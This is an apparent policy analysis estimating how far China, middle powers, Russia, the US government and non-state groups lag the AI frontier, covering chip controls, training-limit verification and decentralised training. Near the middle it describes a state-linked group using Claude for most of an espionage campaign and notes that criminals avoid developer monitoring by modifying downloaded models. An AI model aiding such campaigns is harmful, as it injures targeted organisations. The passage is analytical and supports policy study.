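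The signatories were less than 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, but AI specialists were scarce and could easily find other jobs. Google also gave up little by leaving. Leaked emails put the contract's initial value at about $15 million, when the company's annual revenue exceeded $100 billion. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, perhaps after some delay caused by the protest.

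Much of that effect has since faded. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and its Gemini model is now on the Pentagon's AI portal. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use, but competitors accepted the terms, so the outcome was similar to that of Google's refusal in 2018. Employees or managers at one company can therefore do little to stop a rich government by refusing, unless people at every capable company refuse together.

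Reputational pressure can work better against an institution that depends on outsiders. In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a laboratory it had opened with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. Within days KAIST promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers ended the boycott. A university gains most of its standing from other academics, so even a short boycott was damaging.

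Academic pressure on China has been less effective. In May 2019 the IEEE, a large professional body for engineers, barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers after the United States put the company on the Entity List. Chinese researchers protested, and the IEEE lifted the ban within a week. Huawei continued its AI work throughout. Investors have not been much stricter. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet it listed its shares in Hong Kong a year later.

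A developer's reputation has sometimes mattered little even to democratic governments. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Less than a week later, the Pentagon announced that xAI was one of four companies to receive contracts worth up to $200 million each.

A new coalition would be more exposed than any of these. It would have to persuade senior researchers to leave good jobs, and Leicht thinks they would need a mission they believed in as well as high pay. If researchers came to see the project as a weapons programme or a waste of public money, it could fail to recruit them however much it paid. Suppliers might also be reluctant to sell to it if they expected trouble with Washington. Russia has already lost many of the foreign partners and researchers who might object to working with it, so further disapproval would harm it less.

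### Agreements to limit training

States could also agree not to build frontier AI, but the formal commitments the United States and China have made to each other about AI are much narrower. The two governments held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment restricts one use of AI but does not limit the size of training runs.

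Some researchers want a ban on the largest training runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that for such a policy to work, outsiders must be able to detect some level of AI progress in time, and stopping a project at that level must prevent more capable systems from following.

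Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes one way to detect violations. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The chips' owner would keep records of every large run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on a random sample of chips matched those records. Large violations would be hard to hide. If a secret run used 1% of the declared chips, inspectors who sampled 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of its chips (1 − 0.99^300).

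The method fails for undeclared chips, and China probably has hundreds of thousands of diverted ones. An agreement would therefore need a count of existing chips before inspections could be of much use, and China would have to reveal chips it obtained in breach of American law.

Any fixed limit would also become too loose. If methods improve threefold a year, then in two years a developer could do with about 10^25 operations what takes 10^26 today. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection.

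The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, doubts that arms control suits AI. It argues that weapons treaties usually work by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on a whole industrial base. It also argues that China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to catch up. The first objection is weaker for chips, which inspectors can count, than for models. The second holds only if China would cheat or the rules would bind it less. A limit that both sides kept would stop China from overtaking, which may give Beijing a reason to refuse.

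Supporters of MAIM see the threat of sabotage as a way to get such an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. On this view, governments would let inspectors in because the alternative would be spying and attacks. But the threat might also lead them to hide their projects, which would make inspection harder.

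An agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit AI could be a serious obstacle for everyone else. The two countries control much of the supply of AI chips, and both would have reason to stop a third party from crossing a limit they had accepted. A middle-power coalition could no longer hope to play one against the other, and it would probably have to accept inspections to get chips.

### When fear makes states build

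Threats can also encourage the projects they are meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma, in which each state's attempt to protect itself frightens the others into doing the same. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches human abilities. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is racing towards superintelligence yet, but they fear it would start if the United States did.

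A country that threatens to sabotage an AI system similarly signals how valuable it considers the system. An attack may also make the target want the technology more. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no organised nuclear weapons programme before Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and started a secret one because of the attack. Iraq already had scientists and money, so the attack mainly changed what its leaders wanted.

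Most states that want frontier AI face other obstacles to building it. The June 2026 order on Fable frightened many allied governments, but Leicht, who wrote his plan within days of the order, doubted that they would pay for the plan. Fear is more likely to produce a frontier project in China, which already has the developers and could move money and chips to them quickly. In a middle power, it may lead only to a smaller national model and more orders for American chips.

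## How far a group without a state could get

xAI was two years old when it released Grok 4, so a group doesn't need a state behind it to reach the frontier. But xAI could raise money from investors, order chips from Nvidia and hire researchers openly. A criminal organisation or an armed group can do none of these under its own name, and an open-source collective can do them only on a small scale.

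### What such groups can spend

Grok 4's final training run cost about $490 million at rental prices, and the research behind it may have brought the total to $2–5 billion. The leading developers can now spend far more than that, and far more than other groups can. Anthropic has $134 billion in cash, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*.

| Group | Money | What the figure covers |
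|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI start-up | $2 billion | First large funding round, 2025 |
| Islamic State | Up to $1.9 billion | Revenue in 2014, estimated at King's College London |
| All ransomware gangs together | $814 million | Victims' payments in 2024, estimated by the analysis firm Chainalysis |
| LockBit, a ransomware gang | At least $500 million | Ransoms over about four years, according to US prosecutors |
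| OpenAI as a non-profit | About $135 million | Donations, according to OpenAI |
| Nous Research, which trains models over the internet | $50 million | Funding round in 2025 |

For a private company, the first constraint is usually chips. Investors will put billions into a team with a good record, but a newcomer has to wait behind developers that ordered their chips earlier. Some companies can use public computers. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how the Italian company Domyn pretrained a model of about a trillion parameters on shared computers in the EU. A foundation runs out of money sooner than a company does. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015 but received only a fraction of that as donations, and in 2019 they set up a for-profit arm to raise the rest.

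Money is also the first limit on an open-source collective, because it gives its models away. Some collectives pay contributors in cryptocurrency. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* puts the market value of Bittensor, a network that rewards AI work with its own token, at about $3 billion. The network can't spend that sum on chips, since selling a large share of the tokens would push their price down.

The first obstacle for a criminal organisation is its need for secrecy. LockBit's ransoms would only just have covered the cost of Grok 4's final training run, but most of the money went to the affiliates who carried out the attacks, and prosecutors say the group's leader kept about a fifth. He would have had to launder his share and explain to a supplier why he wanted 160,000 chips. In February 2024 police from several countries seized 34 of LockBit's servers, so the group could hardly have kept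 a large data centre running for three months.

An armed or extremist group would lack a safe place to train a frontier model. Islamic State governed cities and sold oil, but its enemies controlled the air and could have bombed any 224-megawatt data centre. Its revenue fell to at most $870 million in 2016 as it lost territory. Skilled staff would also be a problem. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had plenty of money and science graduates, yet its attempts to make biological weapons failed.

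### Training over the internet

A collective can avoid building a data centre if its members train one model together on chips they already own or rent. The main technical difficulty is communication. In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the text. After each step, the sites exchange the parameter changes they have calculated. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical home upload speed, one such exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take about eight days, and the full training would take 5,000 years.

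A method called DiLoCo lets each site take as many as 500 training steps alone before the sites combine their changes to the model. Developers can also compress those changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that did both. Each participant took 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each would take 146 times as much data (4,096 × 32 / (64 × 14)), and doing so after every step would take about 4,400 times as much. Participants saved the changes they hadn't sent and added them to later rounds. Each exchange took about 70 seconds, after 20 minutes of training.

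These savings make training less efficient, because the models at sites that train alone diverge. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

With this design, every participant also needs enough memory for the whole model. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which *Orion-100B* (Cruz) prices at about $50 an hour. The alternative is to split the model by layers, so that each participant holds one part and passes its results to the next. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes using this approach to train Pluralis-8B with 330 contributing machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips. Although machines joined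 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, the run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

Better methods for training across sites don't necessarily bring a collective closer to the leaders, because large companies can use them too. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions and found no loss of quality. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run across a dozen sites with a combined 10 gigawatts of power.

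### The largest runs so far

The table estimates each run's training compute by the usual rule of thumb.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times as much |
| Consilience, first run, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 1,000 times |
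| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times |
| Orion-100B, 2026, stopped early | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 760,000 times |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed run by training compute. If the trend held, a frontier run in mid-2026 would have used about 5,000 times as much compute.

Developers often advertise the number of parameters instead, which can be very misleading. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped training it after two days to save money. At the speed it reached, training it on 2 trillion tokens would have taken about seven years. 0G Labs (2026) claims an earlier record for a 107-billion-parameter model from July 2025, but that parameter count could also mislead.

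At Cruz's price, training Covenant-72B would have cost $1.6 million, or $2.4 million including the participants whose work the system rejected. The lower figure is based on about 33,000 participant-hours, calculated from the roughly 12 million tokens each participant processed per round. Smaller organizations can therefore afford to pretrain a model this size, although *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) states that only the largest technology companies can afford pretraining. Its claim is true of frontier models.

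Covenant-72B was also far behind the frontier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, about the same as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, notes that its training used only about 160 chips at a time.

### Can collectives catch up?

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends continued from December 2025, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because collectives would struggle to gather enough chips.

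Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Epoch AI calculates that a network with the same computing power could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips and a site for them could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations.

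Even a network with as much spent on equipment as Bitcoin's would only match the size of a frontier run in mid-2026. Both comparisons are also generous estimates of what a group without a state could assemble. Folding@home's volunteers were helping medical research, many of them during the pandemic, and their computers could work independently. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI, so the $30 billion only shows how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them enough.

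Growth also seems to have slowed since Epoch AI wrote. At 20-fold growth a year, somebody should have finished a training run of about 10^25 operations by the end of 2026, but there appears to be no public record of one. The costs at that scale are also unclear. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports promising results for models of a few billion parameters but finds no clear measurements of how costs change as models and networks grow.

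Collectives can also break up. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the team behind Covenant-72B left Bittensor within weeks of announcing the model. Those who remained planned a trillion-parameter model. That summer, contributors to the same part of the network competed by taking turns to improve a shared model. The result, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion parameters.

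### When an old frontier becomes affordable

A group that can't reach the current frontier may still reach an old one, because the cost of a given capability falls every year. The waiting time is:

years = log(starting cost / budget) / log(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose a group has $5 million to match Grok 4, and the cost of doing so falls fivefold a year. Grok 4's final training run cost $490 million in July 2025, so matching it would cost $98 million a year later, $20 million after two years and $4 million after three. The group could afford it in spring 2028. At $2 per GPU-hour, it could rent about 1,150 H100s for 90 days, an order too small to attract much attention.

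The answer depends heavily on the rate, and on how much of the original research the group has to repeat.

| Yearly fall in cost | Final run only, from $490 million | All research included, from $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |
| 5-fold | Spring 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 10-fold | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |

A competent group would probably succeed at some point between the dates in the two columns, because published work would let it skip some but not all of the experiments. A group with no experienced staff might never succeed.

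A group with a fixed budget would still fall further behind the leaders, because each new frontier system costs more than the last and takes longer to become affordable. If frontier costs grow 2.5-fold a year, which is within the range Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the newest system the group can afford becomes only about eight months newer each year (log 5 / (log 5 + log 2.5) = 0.64). The group would therefore fall about four months further behind each year.

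### Why malicious groups would rather modify a published model

A criminal or extremist group has little reason to wait until 2028, since it can download a better model than any it could train. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 26.3% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, while the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 92.8%. The testers used different set-ups, but that can't explain such a large gap.

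Modifying a model also takes much less computing than training one. Covenant-72B's developers used 14.8 billion tokens to turn the finished model into a chat assistant, little more than 1% of the number used to train it. Modifying a model may also be starting to require less skill. Clark describes PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents had ten hours on one H100 to improve small models. The best agent raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, though human teams had reached 51.1% with the same models.

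So far even a well-resourced attacker has preferred to use somebody else's model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude for an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work against about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign because the group was using its service, whereas no developer would have been monitoring a downloaded model.

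Most of the limits described so far act on training. Controls on large chip orders, investment rules and a shortage of researchers therefore hardly affect a group that can run a published model such as Kimi K3 and accept being some months behind the leading developers. The most effective control on such a group's capability may be a developer's decision about whether to publish a model.

Targets can still defend themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski say that AI-assisted campaigns so far have relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Organisations can fix those without knowing which model an attacker has.

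### What the law requires

US law already bars American cloud companies from serving anyone on the US sanctions lists, which include many terrorist groups and some ransomware gangs. Knowingly giving material support, including services and equipment, to a designated foreign terrorist organisation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Providers also have commercial reasons to check large customers. They usually limit what new accounts can rent and ask for contracts and proof of funds before they reserve thousands of chips.

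No general American rule requires cloud companies to verify every customer's identity. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to identify all foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyber-attacks. The reporting requirement relied on an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the proposal appears never to have become final. The researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had suggested in 2023 that companies check only customers who use frontier amounts of computing power. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule on remote access are mainly meant to find Chinese and other restricted users.

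Such checks don't fit open networks well. Lidin and colleagues could say only that at least 70 participants helped to train Covenant-72B, because accounts on the network can change owners. The gatekeeper in Avraham and colleagues' system checks participants' software but not their identities. But a malicious group would gain little from using such a network for a secret project, because strangers would be doing the training.

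Two compute thresholds are already law.

- Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission if a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations. It must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if it publishes the weights.
- California's threshold is 10^26. Developers above it must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with revenue over $500 million must also publish their safety plans.

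Biden's order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked the order.

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU threshold. If the group in the example matched Grok 4 in 2028 entirely through better methods, it would need about 5 × 10^24 operations, also below the threshold. Epoch AI warns that decentralised training limits any regulation that depends on finding large data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* treats the problem as less urgent. That seems right while the largest decentralised run is a thousandth the size of Grok 4's.

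Neither the AI Act nor American federal law makes it a crime to train a large model. Criminals would instead break laws on hacking, money laundering or fraud to pay for the project, and smuggling controlled chips can bring up to 20 years in an American prison. Reporting duties mainly affect companies and open collectives, because a gang that already faces such sentences won't file a report with the European Commission. The law restrains malicious groups mostly by deterring people who might sell to them.

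## Five assessments worked through

How far behind an actor stays depends on how much less computing power it has than the leading developers, and on how fast they add more. A simple formula gives a first estimate:

years behind = ln(frontier compute / actor's compute) / ln(yearly growth)

The result is how long ago the leaders had as much computing power as the actor has now. If the actor has a tenth of the leaders' computing power and theirs grows fivefold a year, the actor is ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4, years behind.

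That version leaves out improvements in methods. If methods also improve threefold a year and the actor learns them as soon as the leaders do, yearly growth in the formula becomes fifteenfold, and a tenfold gap corresponds to only ln 10 / ln 15, or 0.85 years.

The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that the actor spends the same share of its compute on training as the leaders do, and that its compute grows as fast as theirs. If the actor adds no compute, the lag grows by about seven months every year (ln 5 / ln 15), even with free access to new methods. The formula also assumes a working laboratory, so the lag for an actor starting from nothing is longer by the time it takes to hire a team and build a data centre.

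Errors in the chip count have a limited effect on the estimated lag because the formula uses logarithms. If methods spread freely, overstating an actor's compute by a factor of two shortens the estimate by only three months.

### China

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats the usual figure that the United States hosts five times as much AI compute as China. For that gap, the formula gives a lag of seven months if methods spread freely and a year if they don't. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

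The match is partly luck. National totals include chips that have nothing to do with frontier models, and the gap between individual companies is often tenfold or more, which would imply a lag of at least ten months. Chinese developers also shorten the lag by renting chips abroad and distilling American models, neither of which is counted in the national figures.

The observed lag is uncertain too, because developers release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare the follower's model with the leader's model that scored just above it, use the one that scored just below it, or fit a smooth trend. The choice can change the estimated lag substantially. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been four months behind the best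 closed ones, with an average gap of 8 points on its capability index. But Epoch AI also reports that the frontier gains 14 points a year on that index, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Government testers disagree as well. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. CAISI's data show the gap widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index that shows a roughly constant gap, and suggests CAISI may have a political agenda.

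China's first constraint is its shortage of advanced chips and memory, as Qian also argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Losing the chips it rents abroad would make the shortage worse, but the formula suggests that losing between a fifth and a third of its computing power would increase the country's overall lag by only one to two months. The loss would fall very unevenly across companies. One that rented four-fifths of its chips would fall back by about seven months, which is consistent with the long delays Reuters' sources expect at Zhipu and Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts an overall lag of as much as nine months, partly because American developers have also strengthened their defences against distillation.

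If both governments allowed unlimited imports, money would probably be the next limit. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Alibaba and ByteDance are much richer, but they would still have to pay for other parts of a frontier laboratory. Qian says that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Qian also cites an estimate that further training after the main run will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. That training needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is young.

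A lag of six to twelve months seems a reasonable estimate for China over the next year or so. The lower end assumes that China can still use distillation and some foreign chips, while the upper end allows for it losing much of both.

### A coalition of middle powers

Most middle powers aren't trying to match the frontier. Chatham House finds that only the United States and China seek to dominate it, and considers a fully homegrown system unrealistic for Britain. The national programmes are still useful evidence of what a coalition would have to start with.

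The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the most convenient common measure. Raschka (2026) describes version 5.0, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. France's Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 in early November, doing best at knowledge work (40.6) and worst at science (13.0). Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists it as the company's best model. Tom's Hardware gives scores of 65 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

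South Korea's best published scores are from an earlier version of the index. Edaily reports that in August a model called Motif 3 scored 47, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63. The newer version uses different tests, so these results don't show that Motif 3 is better than Mistral Large 4.

| Programme | Money | Chips | Best score on the index |
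|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | €1.7 billion raised in 2025 | 18,000 planned for its first large site | 26, leader 65 (version 5.0) |
| South Korea | $75 billion pledged | Over 260,000 promised by Nvidia | 47, leader 63 (August version) |
| United Arab Emirates | $200 billion committed | A 1 GW site, built in stages | No comparable score |
| India | About $1.2 billion over five years | About 38,000, shared by many users | No comparable score |
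| Britain | £225 million for one supercomputer, Isambard-AI | 5,448 | No national frontier model |
| EU "gigafactories" | €20 billion fund | Up to 500,000 planned, at five sites | None, since these are data centres |

South Korea's result is the most encouraging. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), only two companies had models above 50 on the index in early June, so by this measure Motif 3 was only months behind the leaders. Edaily reports that Motif 3 and Upstage's Solar Pro 4, which scored 42, were the best models from outside the United States and China.

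But the government then dropped Motif from its national model contest. The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that Upstage, SK Telecom and LG advanced, and that the three teams would get 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Even if each team receives that many, it will have the equivalent of about 2,300 H100s, or 1.4% of what Grok 4 needed. South Korea ranked third in the world for notable models in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). Spreading chips among several teams helps a country produce more models but makes it harder to build one at the frontier.

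The United Arab Emirates trained a fairly large model, Falcon 180B, in 2023. Training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, nearly twice as many as South Korea's A.X K1. But by 2025, an Emirati university was building its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen. The gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi is OpenAI's first international Stargate project, so most of its chips may serve an American company. CSET says India also relies on American companies, with Nvidia and AMD supplying its chips and Amazon, Microsoft and Google providing much of its cloud computing.

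The EU's planned data centres would be a much larger contribution if all five are built. With 100,000 Blackwell chips each, they would have the computing power of 1.25 million H100s. If the trend continues, a frontier training run in mid-2028 would need 20 million H100s for 90 days. Even if all five sites were ready by then and used for nothing else, the formula implies that Europe would be 12 to 20 months behind.

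Rankings of national strength can make a coalition look closer to building frontier AI than it is. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) scores countries on energy, chips, data, models and other parts of the supply chain, and places the Netherlands ahead of the EU as a whole. That makes sense as a measure of bargaining power, because the Netherlands has ASML, which makes lithography machines. But the ranking is a poor guide to who could train a model, because training requires data centres, which those machines can't replace.

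The coalition's first constraint is getting its members to commit the money. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026) summarises a June workshop at which experts concluded that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise. They also expected a joint alternative to American and Chinese technology to suffer from collective action problems, in which each member prefers to let the others pay.

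If the members committed something like Leicht's $500 billion, they would next need the United States to keep selling them chips. In his best case, they would have a frontier model about two years after the start. A grid delay like the one at Loughton could add three years, so a realistic range is two to five years from the day the money is available.

### Russia

Chips are the first constraint on Russia. Training Sber's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra probably took about 2 × 10^24 operations, less than a thousandth of the compute used in a frontier run in mid-2026. For a gap that large, the formula gives a lag of 2.6 years if methods spread freely and 4.4 years if they don't.

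Yet the model roughly matched a DeepSeek model from nine months earlier. Adding China's average lag of seven months puts it about 16 months behind the American frontier. This is shorter than the formula's range by a year or more, and the difference is a rough measure of what Russian developers gain from Chinese models and published designs. Späth calls this the "rubber-band dynamic", in which open models repeatedly close most of the gap within months. If China stopped publishing its models, Russia's lag would probably grow towards the formula's range.

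Money would be the next constraint. A project costing $500 billion over four years would take about 5% of Russia's economic output each year, and the country is already paying for a war. Unlimited chip sales would therefore help Russia build models like South Korea's long before it could match the leading developers.

### The US government without its companies

The US government could afford a frontier system, and it already owns some of the world's largest scientific computers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 44,544 AMD chips. On paper, each does about as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. At 40% utilisation, the whole machine could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 11 months, but a mid-2026 frontier run would take four and a half years. The laboratory also needs El Capitan for its main purpose, simulating nuclear weapons.

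In October 2025 the Energy Department announced plans for a bigger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. It would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s and could complete a mid-2026 frontier training run in under ten months. But the department is working with Nvidia and Oracle, so the project isn't independent of private companies.

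The same is true of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. He directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one research platform. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The platform could help scientists use AI and give government staff useful experience, but it is designed for scientific discovery, not to be a government rival to ChatGPT.

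The government could use the Defense Production Act to get more chips quickly. The act lets the president require companies to accept certain government orders and fill them before others. Amazon and Microsoft already rent out computing power as an ordinary service, so an order for it would fit the act fairly well, and their own engineers would keep the cluster running.

The government would find it harder to make a developer train a new model. The rules let a supplier decline an order for something it doesn't normally provide, and Anthropic could argue that a version of Claude without its limits is a different product. Lawyers disagree on whether that argument would succeed. The government also couldn't use the act to make researchers work for it, because the act's power to compel contracts explicitly excludes employment contracts.

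Experienced staff are therefore the first constraint. Ordinary federal salaries stop at about $200,000 a year, a small fraction of the $5–8 million that Leicht budgets for each senior researcher. The contractors that run most of the national laboratories can pay more, but hardly that much. Many of the people the government wants work for the companies it would be trying to do without, and some joined because they object to certain military uses.

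Chips would be the next constraint. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had nearly 40 times El Capitan's capacity. Under the formula, a government laboratory with only El Capitan would be 1.4 to 2.3 years behind. Hiring a team and completing a first training run could add another one to two years. If the government could order enough computing power from cloud companies, most of the remaining delay would come from staffing.

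In practice, the government has little reason to accept such a delay. Even if every American developer refused to work with it, it could run published models on its own machines and be much less than two years behind.

### A private group with $1 billion

Suppose a lawful company with $1 billion spends half of it on computing, and 10–23% of that half goes on the final run, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied. At $2 per H100-hour, the company could afford a run of 4–8 × 10^25 operations. That is between a thirtieth and a seventieth of a mid-2026 frontier run, so by the formula, it would be 1.3 to 2.6 years behind.

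Estimating from the falling cost of old capabilities gives a similar answer. If reproducing all the research behind Grok 4 cost $5 billion in July 2025 and that cost falls fivefold a year, $500 million of computing would be enough to do it by the end of 2026, about a year and a half later. Both calculations assume a competent team, and the group could afford only one such model.

Thinking Machines Lab, which began with about twice as much money, shows how far a strong team can get. Its Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as a small model from Alibaba. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small completed 14.1% of the 60 difficult software engineering tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, compared with 16.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 50.6% for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is weak evidence, because Surge AI wrote the test itself and sells training data to AI developers.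 Google has vastly more chips than Moonshot or Thinking Machines, yet its Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1%, so a developer's compute should not be estimated from one test.

Money binds first for such a group, and the wait for chip deliveries would bind next.

### Errors that change the answer

**Counting announced chips as installed.** The partners in the Abu Dhabi project announced a gigawatt but planned only 200 MW for the first stage. Counting the full gigawatt at that stage would overstate available computing power fivefold and shorten the estimated lag by seven months. Qian thinks much American anxiety about China comes from the same mistake of reading official ambitions as achievements.

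The location of compute can be misleading in a similar way. The Tony Blair Institute estimates that about 10% of the world's compute is outside the United States and China. A coalition that controlled all of it would be only nine months behind, according to the formula. But American companies own many of those chips, and the rest belong to hundreds of organisations that want to use them for something else.

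**Mistaking the price of the final run for the whole cost.** If the private group could spend its entire $1 billion on one final run, the formula would put it only six to nine months behind. Having to pay for staff, experiments and failed attempts as well roughly triples the delay.

**Treating benchmark parity as equal capability.** Stanford found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026). In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points below the leader. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2% on the joint British and American test of cyber-attack skills, more than twice Kimi K3's score.

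CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro helps explain such contradictions. The model roughly matched American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's own set of tests. Many public tests are now so easy that the best models get similar scores. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The gap was wider on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

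CAISI also combines its tests into a single rating, on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

**Adding up constraints that overlap.** Suppose a coalition needs 12 months to recruit a team, 24 months to get chips and 36 months to connect a site to the grid. If it starts all three at once, the wait is 36 months, not 72. Getting the chips a year sooner wouldn't shorten the wait. A three-month training run does add to the total, because it can't start until everything else is ready.

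For constraints on compute, an assessor should instead check how much harm each would do with the others already in place. If China loses a third of its chips and also loses distillation that saved it two-thirds of its training compute, the two losses multiply and the lags add up to about seven months. But the harm from a ban on buying Nvidia chips can't be added in full to the harm from a ban on renting them, since companies rent largely because they can't buy.

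### The five cases compared

In the table, "behind" means how long ago the American frontier was at the level the actor's best system would reach. The ranges are based on frontier compute continuing to grow about fivefold a year. Slower growth would make it easier to catch up.

| Actor | Binds first | Would bind next | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
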